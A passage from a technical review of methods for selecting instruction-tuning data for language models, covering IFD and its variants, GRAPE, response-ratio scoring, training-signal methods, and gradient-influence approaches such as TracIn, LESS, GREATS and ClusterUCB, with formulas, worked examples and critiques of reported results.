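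where both losses are averages per token. A low value means that the instruction makes the response much easier to predict, so the model already knows how to use it. A value close to 1 means that the instruction hardly helps.

A score above 1 means that the response is harder to predict with the instruction than without it. That should rarely happen when the two belong together, so Li and colleagues discard such pairs as mismatched. They then keep the pairs with the highest scores below 1. The weakness of this rule is that it favors pairs just below the cutoff for mismatched ones. An open-ended request such as "Write a story" will also score close to 1, because it leaves most of the response's words undetermined.

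A pretrained model has had little training on instructions, so Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on a small sample before using it to score the whole pool. They grouped the instructions into 100 clusters by embedding, took 10 examples from each and trained the model on these 1,000 for one epoch.

LLaMA 7B trained on the top 5% of Alpaca did better than the official Alpaca model, which was trained on the full dataset. Human raters preferred its answers on 49 of 100 prompts, preferred the official model's on 26 and called 25 ties. The average over four benchmarks rose from 50.2 to 52.1, but only two of them improved, and MMLU fell from 41.7 to 36.5. With 10% of WizardLM, a set of 70,000 more complex instructions, the human result was closer (37 wins, 31 losses) and the benchmark average fell from 52.8 to 51.6. Random subsets of 5% to 15% of Alpaca did worse than the full dataset in these tests,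 contrary to the later result in *The Harder The Better*, and subsets with low IFD did worst.

### Two formulas with one name

Later papers kept the name and changed the formula. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Superfiltering*, divide the perplexity with the instruction by the perplexity without it, and Lin and colleagues do the same. Because perplexity is the exponential of the loss, this gives

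$$\text{IFD}_{\text{PPL}}(x,y) = \frac{e^{L(y \mid x)}}{e^{L(y)}} = e^{L(y \mid x) - L(y)}.$$

The original formula depends on the proportion by which the instruction cuts the loss, and the newer one depends on the absolute amount. The two exceed 1 in exactly the same cases, so they agree on which pairs to discard. Below 1 they can rank the same two examples in opposite orders:

| | Loss with instruction | Loss without | Ratio of losses | Ratio of perplexities |
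|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example one | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Example two | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

A selector using losses would pick example one first, and a selector using perplexities would pick example two. Because a loss cannot be negative, the ratio of perplexities cannot fall below $e^{-L(y)}$, which is 0.55 for example two. Example two would therefore outrank example one even if example two's instruction made its response perfectly predictable. The perplexity version favours responses that are easy to predict without any instruction, such as boilerplate. Anyone reusing a published IFD threshold needs to check which formula produced it.

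### Small models scoring for large ones

*Superfiltering* scores examples with a much smaller model than the one being fine-tuned. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, computes the IFD of every example, and the examples with the highest scores below 1 are used to train LLaMA 2 with 7 or 13 billion parameters. GPT-2 gets no preliminary training. Filtering this way was about 20 times faster than scoring with LLaMA 2 7B.

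The evidence for the shortcut is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The table compares GPT-2's rankings with those of LLaMA 2 7B. Alpaca-GPT4 is a version of Alpaca with answers written by GPT-4.

| Dataset | Correlation, perplexity | Correlation, IFD | Shared picks, top 5% | Shared picks, top 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.73 | 0.68 | 28% | 49% |
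| Alpaca-GPT4 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 24% | 51% |
| WizardLM | 0.76 | 0.80 | 42% | 61% |

The correlations are high, but they describe the whole ranking, and selection uses only the top of it. At a 5% budget, more than half of the examples selected with GPT-2 differ from those selected with LLaMA 2 on every dataset. A larger scorer doesn't reliably increase the overlap. On Alpaca-GPT4, only 18% of the top examples from GPT-2 XL, which is 12 times the size of GPT-2, were also top examples for LLaMA 2. Still, models trained on GPT-2's selections beat models trained on the full data in comparisons judged by GPT-4, for every combination of model, dataset and budget that *Superfiltering* reports. Agreement with the large model may therefore matter less than the method's rationale suggests.

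Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, retested IFD, in its perplexity form, on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They compared each model with one trained on the full data, using a winning score of 1 plus the share of wins minus the share of losses, so 1 means parity. Models trained on 10% of the data scored between 1.19 and 1.29 when IFD chose the subset and between 1.08 and 1.14 when DEITA's scorers did. These comparisons included no random subset, and the benchmark results were mixed. For Llama 3.1 8B on Alpaca-GPT4, IFD selection raised the GSM8K score from 47.5 to 53.4 but lowered BBH from 40.9 to 35.5. The pools held at most 70,000 examples, so it is unclear how well IFD works on pools of millions.

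Han and Huang also tested whether hard examples help a model with related ones. They put each example into the prompt as a worked demonstration and measured how far it lowered the IFD of related examples. The top tenth by IFD and the top tenth by this measure shared 10% of their examples on one dataset and 14% on the other, close to the 10% expected by chance. Across the full rankings, the correlations were weakly positive (0.39 and 0.26), although the paper's abstract describes the relation as negative. A weighted version of the new measure worked about as well as IFD for selecting training data, winning three of four comparisons and losing the fourth, each by less than 0.02.

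*How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the gradients produced in Qwen2.5 7B by the 200 WizardLM examples with the highest IFD and the 200 with the lowest. In one set of attention weights, the high-IFD examples gave gradients about a third as large (1.4 against 4.6) but spread over roughly ten times as many directions (132 against 13). Examples that scored high on InsTag's tag count, on GPT-4o's difficulty ratings or on a reward model showed the same pattern. Length could explain part of this pattern, since a one-word answer gives the model only one or two predictions to learn from. The study did not train models on data selected by these gradient properties.

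### Choosing the answer that fits

Selecting for high perplexity or high IFD favours examples that the model predicts badly. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, recommend the opposite when choosing between answers to the same instruction. Their method, GRAPE, starts from instructions that each have several answers, written by different models. It uses the base model to compute the probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ of each answer and keeps the most probable one for each instruction. Zhang, Dai and Peng argue that pretraining gives a model broad abilities, which fine-tuning on a much smaller dataset in an unfamiliar style can damage.

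A controlled test of GRAPE used answers from six models to about 80,800 coding, maths and logic problems, filtered for correctness. Across four base models, training on the answers GRAPE selected beat training only on answers from Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest of the six, by 2.7 to 13.8 points. It also beat training on three times as many answers chosen at random. The strongest available model was therefore not necessarily the best teacher for a given model.

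A second test used existing answers to 350,400 instructions from the open training data of two model families, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2. Every row of this table uses the same instructions, and each score is an average over six measures of general ability.

| Answers used for training | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least probable | 30.8 | 25.5 | 42.6 |
| Random | 32.8 | 28.1 | 46.1 |
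| Most probable (GRAPE) | 35.9 | 31.9 | 48.6 |
| All 1.03 million | 34.2 | 29.9 | 44.8 |

This is stronger evidence than most in the field, because the random baseline differs from GRAPE only in the choice of answer and the order is the same for all three models. The rule as written favours short answers, because the probability of a whole answer shrinks with every added token. Ranking by average loss per token would remove that effect.

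Training answers can fit a model too closely. The model's own answers would be the most probable, and Zhang and colleagues tested something close to this by training base models on answers from fine-tuned copies of the same models. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 29.4 with these answers and 36.8 with the original dataset. They attribute the drop to a loss of variety.

GRAPE and IFD conflict less than they seem to, because GRAPE chooses among answers to the same instruction and IFD is mainly used to choose among instructions. Suppose an easy problem has two correct answers with average losses of 0.4 and 0.9, and a hard problem has two with losses of 1.1 and 1.8. Ranking all four from highest to lowest perplexity puts the hard problem's less familiar answer first, at 1.8. GRAPE keeps the lower-loss answer to each problem, at 0.4 and 1.1. A developer with room for one example might reasonably want the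 hard problem with its more familiar answer, at 1.1. The two methods do conflict when each instruction has only one answer, because a high loss could then come from a hard problem or from unfamiliar writing, and there is no way to tell which from the loss alone.

### Response length relative to prompt length

Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, compared four scores that require no forward pass through the model being trained:

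- **Length** is the number of tokens in the whole example.
- **Response ratio** is the number of response tokens divided by the number of prompt tokens.
- **Semantic density** is higher when the response uses rarer words.
- **Alignment** is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the response.

For each score, they sorted the training examples and cut the list into three bins with roughly equal numbers of tokens, because equal numbers of examples would have given the bin with the longest texts far more training. They then trained a separate model on each bin, which made 48 runs across two base models (Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B), two datasets (Natural Instructions and FLAN), four scores and three bins. Each run used about a third of a 10% sample of its dataset. They counted a score as useful if training on its top bin gave lower perplexity on held-out examples and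 answers that Claude Sonnet 5 rated higher.

Response ratio was the most consistent predictor. Its top bin gave the lowest perplexity in every setting, whereas the best alignment bin was the top one on Natural Instructions but the middle one on FLAN. This may be because 49% of the examples with the highest response ratios fell into the top alignment bin on Natural Instructions, while 49% fell into the middle bin on FLAN.

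Necula and colleagues tested this explanation with 24 further "cross-ablation" runs. They removed the examples with the highest response ratios, sorted the rest by alignment and trained again. On FLAN, the middle alignment bin lost its advantage. When they instead removed the examples with the highest alignment and sorted the rest by response ratio, the results for Qwen barely changed. Much of the benefit attributed to alignment was apparently due to response ratio.

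The likely explanation is that the SFT loss covers only the response, so long prompts use up the token budget while adding little training signal. In FLAN's top bin, the median prompt had 44 tokens and the median answer had 24.5, compared with 113.5 and 3 in the other two bins. In a typical high-ratio example, the prompt asks for a positive restaurant review and the response is a full review. In a typical low-ratio example, the prompt contains the review and asks for its sentiment, and the response is just "positive".

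With total tokens held equal, the bin with the highest response ratio gives the model many more tokens to learn from, so response ratio may measure the quantity of supervision more than its quality. A developer who needs a good classifier can't discard the short answers. The evidence is weaker for answer quality than for perplexity because the ranges of uncertainty around Claude's ratings overlapped heavily. Every run used a single random seed, and the study compared bins with one another but had no random baseline. Still, response ratio takes almost no compute, and long responses also did well in Lin and colleagues' table, so any more elaborate score should have to outperform it.

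### Signals read from training

The scores so far describe a model at one moment. Other methods track what happens when a model trains on the examples, on the theory that the model visibly learns from useful ones.

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, do this with a small stand-in model. Their method, GradFiltering, attaches five independently initialised LoRA adapters to GPT-2, trains them on the whole pool for two epochs and records the size of each example's gradient in both. Let $G_1$ and $G_2$ be an example's average gradient size across the adapters in the first and second epochs, and $V_2$ the variance across adapters in the second. The score is

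$$u = \frac{G_1 - G_2}{G_1 + \epsilon} \cdot \frac{1}{V_2 + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If an example's gradient shrinks from 4 to 1, the first factor is 0.75. With a variance of 0.5 the score is 1.5, and with a variance of 2 it is only 0.375. The first factor rewards learning, and the second penalises examples on which the adapters disagree, which may be noisy or ambiguous.

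Multiplying all of an example's gradients by ten leaves the first factor unchanged but increases the variance a hundredfold. The score therefore favours examples with small gradients late in training, even when the adapters agree equally well in relative terms. It also ignores the direction of the gradients, which matters most in methods that compare gradients with a target task.

Yuan and colleagues compared GradFiltering with random selection and Superfiltering in 24 settings, using LLaMA 2 models, two versions of Alpaca and budgets of 5% to 15% of the data. GradFiltering matched or beat both in 19 settings. For the 7-billion-parameter model with full fine-tuning on 10% of Alpaca, the winning scores were 0.95 for random selection, 1.08 for Superfiltering and 1.16 for GradFiltering. In one of the other five settings, Superfiltering beat GradFiltering by 1.15 to 1.01. Human raters also compared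 two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained on the 10% of Alpaca that GradFiltering selected and the other on the full dataset. They preferred the first by 44 to 37, with 19 ties, a margin that chance could easily produce. Training loss fell faster on GradFiltering's subset than on Superfiltering's, but it would also fall faster if the examples were just easier.

LEAD, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, takes its signal from the fine-tuning run itself. Training computes a loss for each example in a batch anyway, so LEAD reuses those losses to decide what to train on next. Two problems arise. The loss dates from before the latest parameter update, and it fluctuates from step to step. LEAD handles both by updating a running utility $u_t$ for each example:

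$$u_t = (1-b)\,\big[L_{t-1} + \Delta_t\big] + b\,u_{t-1}.$$

Here $L_{t-1}$ is the loss before the update, $\Delta_t$ is the predicted change in loss from the update, and $b$ sets the weight of past utilities. LEAD predicts the change from gradients computed in the previous step and in the last step that used similar data. With $b = 0.1$, the best value in the paper's tests, a loss of 1.5, a predicted change of −0.2 and an earlier utility of 2.0 give a new utility of $0.9 \times 1.3 + 0.1 \times 2.0 = 1.37$.

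Before training, LEAD sorts the pool into groups by IFD and then by type of task. In each round, a bandit algorithm (a method that favors options with high past rewards but still tries those it has chosen less often) picks a difficulty group. LEAD trains on the examples with the highest utility in that group and uses the resulting fall in utility as the group's reward. With 15,000 examples, the average scores were 66.6 for Llama 3.1 8B, 58.4 for Mistral 7B and 72.6 for Qwen2 7B. These scores are 6 to 11 points above random selection and 5 to 6 points above training on the full pool.

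More than half of the gain over random selection came from TyDiQA for all three models, while MMLU improved by about a point or less. In ablations on Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the utility with random choice inside each group still gave 63.4, compared with 57.7 for plain random selection. The grouping and the bandit therefore produced about two thirds of the improvement, and the utility formula produced the rest. Using perplexity inside the groups gave 59.6 and IFD gave 60.6, both worse than choosing at random there. LEAD needs one initial pass over the pool, which took 10.3 hours, while standard IFD selection took 98 hours.

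Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-DPO*, measure learning more directly, in models that handle both images and text. They pick about 5% of the pool as a varied probe set and draw batches of 1,024 examples from it. For each batch they record every example's loss $\ell^0$, train the target model for one step, record the new loss $\ell^1$ and then restore the original model. An example's gain is

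$$g = \log\frac{\ell^0}{\ell^1},$$

so a fall in loss from 2.0 to 1.6 gives a gain of 0.22. After 16 such rounds, they turn the gains into preference pairs in which the "better" example is the one whose loss fell more. A small network learns from these pairs to score the rest of the pool from embeddings. Despite the method's name, its loss reduces to the ordinary reward-model loss, because every example has the same reference probability and the reference terms cancel.

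The final selection combines the learned score with a quality rating from a judge model and a bonus for differing from the examples already chosen. On Vision-Flan, a set of about 186,000 image-and-text examples, models trained on the selected 5%, 10% and 15% of the data reached 100.8%, 102.6% and 102.7% of the full-data model's performance. Random subsets of the same sizes reached 93.0%, 95.3% and 93.8%.

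An ablation at the 10% budget separates the terms:

| Terms used in selection | Performance relative to full data |
|---|---|
| Learned preference only | 92.3% |
| Learned preference and quality | 93.3% |
| Random selection | 95.3% |
| Learned preference and diversity | 99.3% |
| Quality and diversity | 100.2% |
| All three | 102.6% |

Selecting examples using only the signal from the target model worked worse than selecting them at random. Sun and colleagues explain that the examples whose loss falls fastest tend to be easy and similar to each other. Adding the signal to quality and diversity raised the score by 2.4 points, but random selection scored 1.5 points lower with 15% of the data than with 10%, so differences of this size may be partly noise.

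Taking the one-step measurements on a copy of the target model that had already trained on a random 5% of the data lowered performance at the 5% budget from 100.8% to 93.2%, about the level of random selection. At the 15% budget, the drop was only one point. GPT-2 may be an adequate stand-in for ranking instructions by difficulty, but a measure of what a particular model will learn next can go out of date after a little training.

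## Estimating which examples lower the loss on a target task

When there is a query set, selection can target the task directly by estimating each training example's influence, which is how much training on it changes the loss on a target example. Classical influence functions estimate how that loss would change if the model were retrained without the training example. Most selection methods for language models use a simpler estimate of how much a single training step on the example changes the loss.

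### Removing an example and retraining

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, wanted to find the training examples most responsible for a model's prediction. The exact way is to delete one example, retrain and compare, which takes a separate training run for every example. Influence functions, an older technique from statistics, replace the retraining with a formula. It gives an example $z$ slightly more weight in the training loss, works out how the best parameters would shift, and rescales the shift to match a deletion. For a model trained on $n$ examples, deleting $z$ changes the loss on a target example $q$ by about

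$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla \ell(\theta; q)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(\theta; z).$$

A positive value means that the loss on $q$ would rise without $z$, so $z$ is helpful. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Its inverse gives more weight to directions of low curvature, because moving the parameters in those directions raises the loss on the other training examples less. If the loss curves four times as sharply along one parameter as along another, a gradient along the first gets a quarter of the weight of an equal gradient along the second.

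The formula assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point, and that training has reached that point. Koh and Liang tested it on a simple classifier of handwritten digits, where these assumptions are reasonable. For the 500 training examples with the largest estimated effects, the predicted changes closely matched those measured by retraining. A fine-tuned language model meets neither assumption. The Hessian of a 7-billion-parameter model also has about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so in practice it must be approximated.

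The effect of deleting an example can also be a misleading measure of its influence. If the training set has two copies of an example, deleting one may change nothing, even though the two together matter a great deal (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020, *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*).

### Following the loss through training

Pruthi and colleagues measure how far the loss on a target example falls each time the model trains on a given example. Suppose the model has parameters $\theta_t$ and takes one step of plain gradient descent on $z$ with learning rate $\eta$, which sets the step size:

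$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla \ell(\theta_t; z).$$

If the step is small, the target loss changes almost linearly, so its new value is roughly the old value plus the gradient times the change in parameters:

$$\ell(\theta_{t+1}; q) \approx \ell(\theta_t; q) + \nabla \ell(\theta_t; q) \cdot (\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t).$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives the fall in loss on the target example:

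$$\ell(\theta_t; q) - \ell(\theta_{t+1}; q) \approx \eta\,\nabla \ell(\theta_t; q) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_t; z).$$

The estimate is therefore the learning rate times the dot product of two gradients. It is positive when a step that lowers the loss on $z$ also lowers the loss on $q$. Computing it requires neither a Hessian nor a fully trained model.

Recomputing these gradients at every step would mean replaying the whole training run. Pruthi and colleagues' practical version, TracIn, uses a few saved checkpoints $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N$ and adds up the results:

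$$\text{Inf}(z, q) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \eta_i\,\nabla \ell(\theta_i; q) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_i; z).$$

The sum is also meaningful for an example that was never in the training set. It then estimates how training on the example at each checkpoint would have changed the target loss, which is the information needed to decide whether to select it.

In a small digit classifier, the predicted and actual changes in loss per step had a correlation of 0.978. TracIn was also good at finding wrong labels. Pruthi and colleagues mislabeled 10% of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and ranked each image by its influence on its own loss. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, while the top fifth of a ranking by influence functions contained less than half. However, results from small image models are weak evidence about language models, and an estimate for single steps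 cannot predict the result of a whole training run on different data.

### How LESS selects data

The best-known application to instruction data is LESS, which Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, tested on a pool of about 270,000 examples. Using TracIn for selection is circular at first sight, because the checkpoints come from a training run and the run depends on the selected data. LESS gets around this with a short preliminary run on random data. The procedure is as follows:

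1. Train the model with LoRA on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs, and save a checkpoint after each. For Llama 2 7B, this trains 135 million added parameters, about 2% of the model's size.
2. At each checkpoint, compute the gradient of every candidate's loss and convert it into the step that Adam would take.
3. Compress each result to 8,192 numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix of ones and minus ones. These are the example's gradient features.
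4. Compress the gradients of the query examples with the same matrix, then average them within each subtask, such as one subject of MMLU or one language of TyDiQA.
5. Compute the cosine similarity between each candidate and each subtask at every checkpoint, and add up the four values, weighted by the learning rate.
6. Give each candidate its highest score on any subtask, keep the top 5% of the pool and train the final model on it.

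The Adam conversion follows from the derivation above, in which the candidate determines the change in parameters. With Adam, that change is not the raw gradient but

$$\Gamma(z; \theta) = \frac{m}{\sqrt{v + \epsilon}},$$

where $m$ and $v$ are the running averages of the gradient and its square after adding $z$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The preliminary run supplies the earlier history of both averages. The query examples keep their raw gradients, because they enter the derivation only through the slope of the target loss. The score of candidate $z$ on subtask $j$ is then

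$$\text{Inf}(z, j) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \eta_i \cos\big(\nabla \ell(\theta_i; j),\, \Gamma(z; \theta_i)\big),$$

where $\nabla \ell(\theta_i; j)$ is the subtask's average gradient.

Random projection works because multiplying by a large random matrix roughly preserves the dot products between vectors. At two bytes per number, it shrinks the features for 270,000 examples at four checkpoints from about 290 terabytes to 17.7 gigabytes. Xia and colleagues can reuse these smaller features for any new target task.

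LESS ranks candidates by their highest subtask score, which favours specialised examples. Suppose one candidate scores 0.30 on law and 0.02 on each of the other 56 subjects of MMLU, while another scores 0.05 on all 57. LESS ranks the first candidate higher, even though its average is about 0.025 and the second's is 0.05.

### Dot product or cosine

LESS departs from the derivation by using cosine similarity, which ignores the size of the candidate's gradient, whereas the predicted fall in loss is a dot product, which grows with that size. A model with two parameters illustrates the advantages and drawbacks of each measure. Let the target gradient be (1, 0.5), and suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C. The last two columns give the actual fall in target loss after one step of plain gradient descent, assuming the target loss has a curvature of 1 in every direction.

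| Candidate | Gradient | Dot product | Cosine | Fall in loss, learning rate 0.01 | Fall in loss, learning rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.6) | 1.2 | 0.99 | 0.012 | 0.114 |
| B | (5, −6) | 2.0 | 0.23 | 0.017 | −0.105 |
| C | (0.1, 0.05) | 0.125 | 1.00 | 0.001 | 0.012 |

The dot product ranks the candidates B, A, C. This order is correct for very small steps, and C is correctly scored as nearly worthless for a single step. But B moves the second parameter the wrong way and scores well only because its gradient is large. At a learning rate of 0.1, a step on B overshoots and raises the target loss. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) mentions the same problem in real data, where the influence of outliers with very large gradients is overestimated.

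Cosine similarity ranks the examples C, A, B. It correctly ranks B last, since most of B's gradient is unrelated to the target. But it ranks C first because C's gradient points in exactly the right direction, even though a step on C lowers the target loss only about a tenth as much as a step on A. A gradient as small as C's may mean that the model has already learned the example. Neither measure ranks A first, though A is the best choice at the larger learning rate and a good one at the smaller.

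In instruction data, the size of a gradient depends heavily on the length of the answer. LESS averages the loss over the tokens of the answer, so an example's gradient is the average of its token gradients, which partly cancel. Suppose each token's gradient combines a shared part of size 1 with an independent random part of size 3. Averaging over a 100-token answer shrinks the random part to $3/\sqrt{100} = 0.3$, while in a one-token answer it stays at 3. The random part is as likely to lower the dot product as to raise it, but a selector keeps only the highest-ranked examples, so short answers whose random parts happen to raise the dot product displace other examples. Xia and colleagues note that the tokens of a real answer are not independent, but they found that gradients shrink as answers get longer.

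They compared the two measures on Llama 2 7B and left the rest of LESS unchanged. Each cell gives the test score, followed by the average length in tokens of the selected examples.

| Test | Random 5% | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.5 (105) | 47.3 (11) | 50.2 (15) |
| TyDiQA | 52.7 (105) | 52.3 (20) | 56.2 (44) |
| BBH | 38.9 (105) | 37.4 (19) | 41.5 (101) |

Selecting by dot product was worse than selecting at random on two of the three tests. Selecting by cosine similarity still gave short examples for MMLU, where the answers are single letters, but much longer ones for BBH, where the query examples include worked reasoning.

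### Results and transfer to other models

Xia and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 5% of the pool and averaged the results over three runs. For the fifth column, they used Llama 2 7B to select the data for the other two models.

| Test and model | Untrained | Random 5% | LESS 5% | Selected by Llama 2 7B, 5% | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama 2 7B | 45.6 | 46.5 | 50.2 | – | 51.6 |
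| MMLU, Llama 2 13B | 55.3 | 53.4 | 54.0 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| MMLU, Mistral 7B | 62.4 | 60.0 | 61.8 | 60.6 | 60.4 |
| TyDiQA, Llama 2 7B | 46.4 | 52.7 | 56.2 | – | 54.0 |
| TyDiQA, Llama 2 13B | 53.1 | 53.0 | 54.6 | 57.5 | 54.3 |
| TyDiQA, Mistral 7B | 49.6 | 56.9 | 60.3 | 61.7 | 57.7 |
| BBH, Llama 2 7B | 38.3 | 38.9 | 41.5 | – | 43.2 |
| BBH, Llama 2 13B | 46.2 | 47.0 | 50.6 | 49.9 | 50.8 |
| BBH, Mistral 7B | 54.9 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 |

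LESS beat random selection in all nine comparisons, by 0.6 to 3.7 points, although the paper's text reports gains of 2 to 5 points. In five of the nine, it also beat training on the full pool while using a twentieth of the data. On MMLU, however, the two stronger models scored highest before any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning on data selected by LESS lowered their scores, though by less than random selection did.

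Llama 2 7B trained directly on the query examples scored 47.3 on MMLU, 52.8 on TyDiQA and 36.5 on BBH, all below LESS. A 5% budget can also be too small when the pool contains a lot of relevant data. On GSM8K, LESS scored 21.0 and random selection 17.0, but training on the full pool scored 30.5 because the pool contained many similar maths problems.

Comparing gradients can identify examples of similar tasks even when their wording differs. Given a Bengali question about a passage, a selector that matched words and one that compared embeddings both chose Bengali examples of unrelated tasks, such as classifying hate speech. LESS, which compares gradients, chose an English example of answering a question about a passage.

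The preliminary run mattered more than any other step in the procedure. Without it, selecting examples with gradients from the original Llama 2 7B gave an average score of 46.2, about the same as random selection (46.0). The standard run on 5% of the pool raised the average to 49.3, and a run on the whole pool raised it to 50.5. Using one checkpoint instead of four lowered the average from 49.3 to 47.8. The Adam correction contributed less. With the longest preliminary run, selecting examples with raw gradients gave an average of 49.7, 0.8 points below the Adam version, though it did slightly better on TyDiQA.

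One model can select data for another if their gradients put the examples in roughly the same order. Llama 2 7B's selections beat random selection in all six transfer tests, and in four of them they did at least as well as the target model's own selections. A developer can therefore score the pool with a small model and train a larger one, but this doesn't always work. Xia and colleagues also tried models from the Pythia family on TyDiQA, with one run each. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia scored 32.6 when trained on data selected by the 1-billion-parameter version, compared with 14.9 on random data. Llama 2 7B scored 51.7 on the same selected data, slightly below its 52.7 on random data, and 48.7 on data selected by the smallest Pythia, which has 14 million parameters.

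### Selecting within each training batch

Computing the gradient features for LESS took 48 hours on one A100 graphics processor, while comparing them with the query set took less than a minute. Faster versions therefore try to reduce the work of computing gradients.

Training computes gradients anyway, and Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *GREATS*, make use of this by selecting during the training run. At every step, their method draws a random batch, scores its examples against a few target examples and updates the model using only the best half. It chooses examples one at a time, and the value of adding example $i$ to those already chosen, $S$, is approximately

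$$\eta\, g_i \cdot g_q \;-\; \eta^2\, g_i^\top H_q \sum_{s \in S} g_s,$$

where $g$ stands for a gradient and $H_q$ is the Hessian of the target loss. The first term is the TracIn estimate. The second lowers the score of an example that resembles those already chosen, which LESS does not do.

To save time, GREATS replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, as if the curvature were 1 in every direction. Suppose a batch contains two copies of candidate A from the two-parameter example, and the learning rate is 0.1. The first copy has a value of 0.12, and choosing it reduces the value of the second by about 10%, to $0.12 - 0.01 \times 1.17 = 0.108$. But at a learning rate of 0.00002, the peak rate in LESS, the reduction would be only about 0.002%. At that rate, the correction with the identity matrix would hardly ever change the order of the candidates, so most of the benefit probably comes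 from the first term.

The method is fast because it can find a dot product of gradients without computing either gradient in full. In a linear layer, the gradient for one token is the outer product of two vectors, the layer's input $a$ and the error signal $\delta$ that comes back from the loss. The dot product of two such gradients is

$$(a_i \cdot a_q)\,(\delta_i \cdot \delta_q).$$

For example, the inputs (1, 2) and (2, 0) have a dot product of 2, and the error signals (3, 1) and (1, 1) have a dot product of 4, so the gradients have a dot product of 8. Multiplying out the two 2-by-2 gradients gives the same answer. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this shortcut replaces operations on 16.8 million numbers with two dot products of length 4,096. A backward pass produces all the vectors, so adding the target examples to the batch is enough.

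For longer texts, the calculation has to cover every pairing of a training token with a target token. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) finds that it therefore uses less compute than calculating the gradients directly only for some text lengths and numbers of target examples. In the GREATS paper's own test, on a small GPT model, regular training processed 76.2 examples per second, GREATS processed 71.3, and a version that computed each gradient in full processed 4.2.

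Compared with training on whole batches, GREATS raised the average score over nine MMLU subjects from 50.4 to 54.2 and the TyDiQA score from 54.3 to 55.0. Every MMLU subject score is a multiple of 2%, which suggests only 50 questions per subject. If so, the MMLU gain is 17 more correct answers out of 450. The paper does not compare GREATS with choosing a random half of each batch.

*Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026) proposes Loom, a method that scores each example against the rest of its batch and so needs no query set. The paper also includes a random baseline in tests on Llama 3.1 8B. The figures are averages over four tests, with some training answers deliberately corrupted.

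| Selection within each batch | No corruption | 20% corrupted | 40% corrupted | Corrupted share of selected examples, at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (whole batch) | 54.2 | 51.1 | 47.4 | 20.0% |
| Random | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.7 | 20.0% |
| Highest loss | 52.8 | 47.2 | 41.9 | 43.6% |
| GREATS | 54.6 | 52.7 | 50.1 | 9.8% |
| Loom | 56.5 | 55.4 | 53.3 | 3.6% |

With clean data, GREATS was two points better than random selection and only slightly better than using the whole batch. Its advantage grew as the data got worse. Selecting the examples with the highest loss more than doubled the share of corrupted answers, which supports the objection that perplexity cannot distinguish incorrect examples from difficult ones.

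The scores in GREATS assume plain gradient descent. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) extends this kind of calculation to Adam, and *OPUS* (2026) does so for pretraining. *PRISM* (2026) also corrects for the uneven scale of gradients across parameters and, like Loom, works without a query set.

### Simpler gradients and fewer of them

LESS can also use only part of each gradient. *LESSER* (2026) takes gradients only from the model's output layer, which made computing the features 17.8 times faster. Across five tasks and four models, its scores were on average 1.3 points above or below those of LESS. Random selection differed from LESS by 2.6 points, so the shortcut loses some of the full method's precision.

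Another option is to score only the examples that look promising. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ClusterUCB*, start from the observation that examples with similar gradients should have similar influence. After 20 training steps, they compute a gradient for every example and sort the pool into 150 clusters. A bandit algorithm then decides which cluster to sample from next. Each draw takes a random example from the chosen cluster and computes its full LESS score, and the algorithm favours the cluster with the highest value of

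$$U_c = \mu_c + \sigma_c,$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores drawn from cluster $c$ so far. If one cluster has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and another has 0.06 and 0.09, their values are 0.12 and 0.15. The algorithm draws from the second cluster despite its lower average, because its best examples are probably better. To get initial estimates, it spends the first 5% of its draws across all the clusters in proportion to their size.

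ClusterUCB scores 20% of the pool and trains on the best quarter of those examples, or 5% of the pool. On Llama 2 7B, the average score over MMLU, TyDiQA, GSM8K and HumanEval was 32.5 with random selection, 36.3 with LESS and 36.8 with ClusterUCB. Without clustering, scoring a random 20% of the pool and keeping the best examples gave 34.6, so it achieved more than half of LESS's gain over random selection. ClusterUCB found 69% to 94% of the true top examples, depending on the task, while drawing from clusters at random found 19% to 26%.

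The 20% figure leaves out the gradients used for clustering. ClusterUCB computes one gradient per example for clustering and four more for each example in a fifth of the pool, an average of 1.8 per example. LESS computes 4, so the saving is 55%, not 80%. On a newer model, Qwen2.5 3B, both methods scored below random selection on HumanEval (36.9 for LESS, 38.1 for ClusterUCB and 38.4 for random), though the differences were little more than the run-to-run variation.

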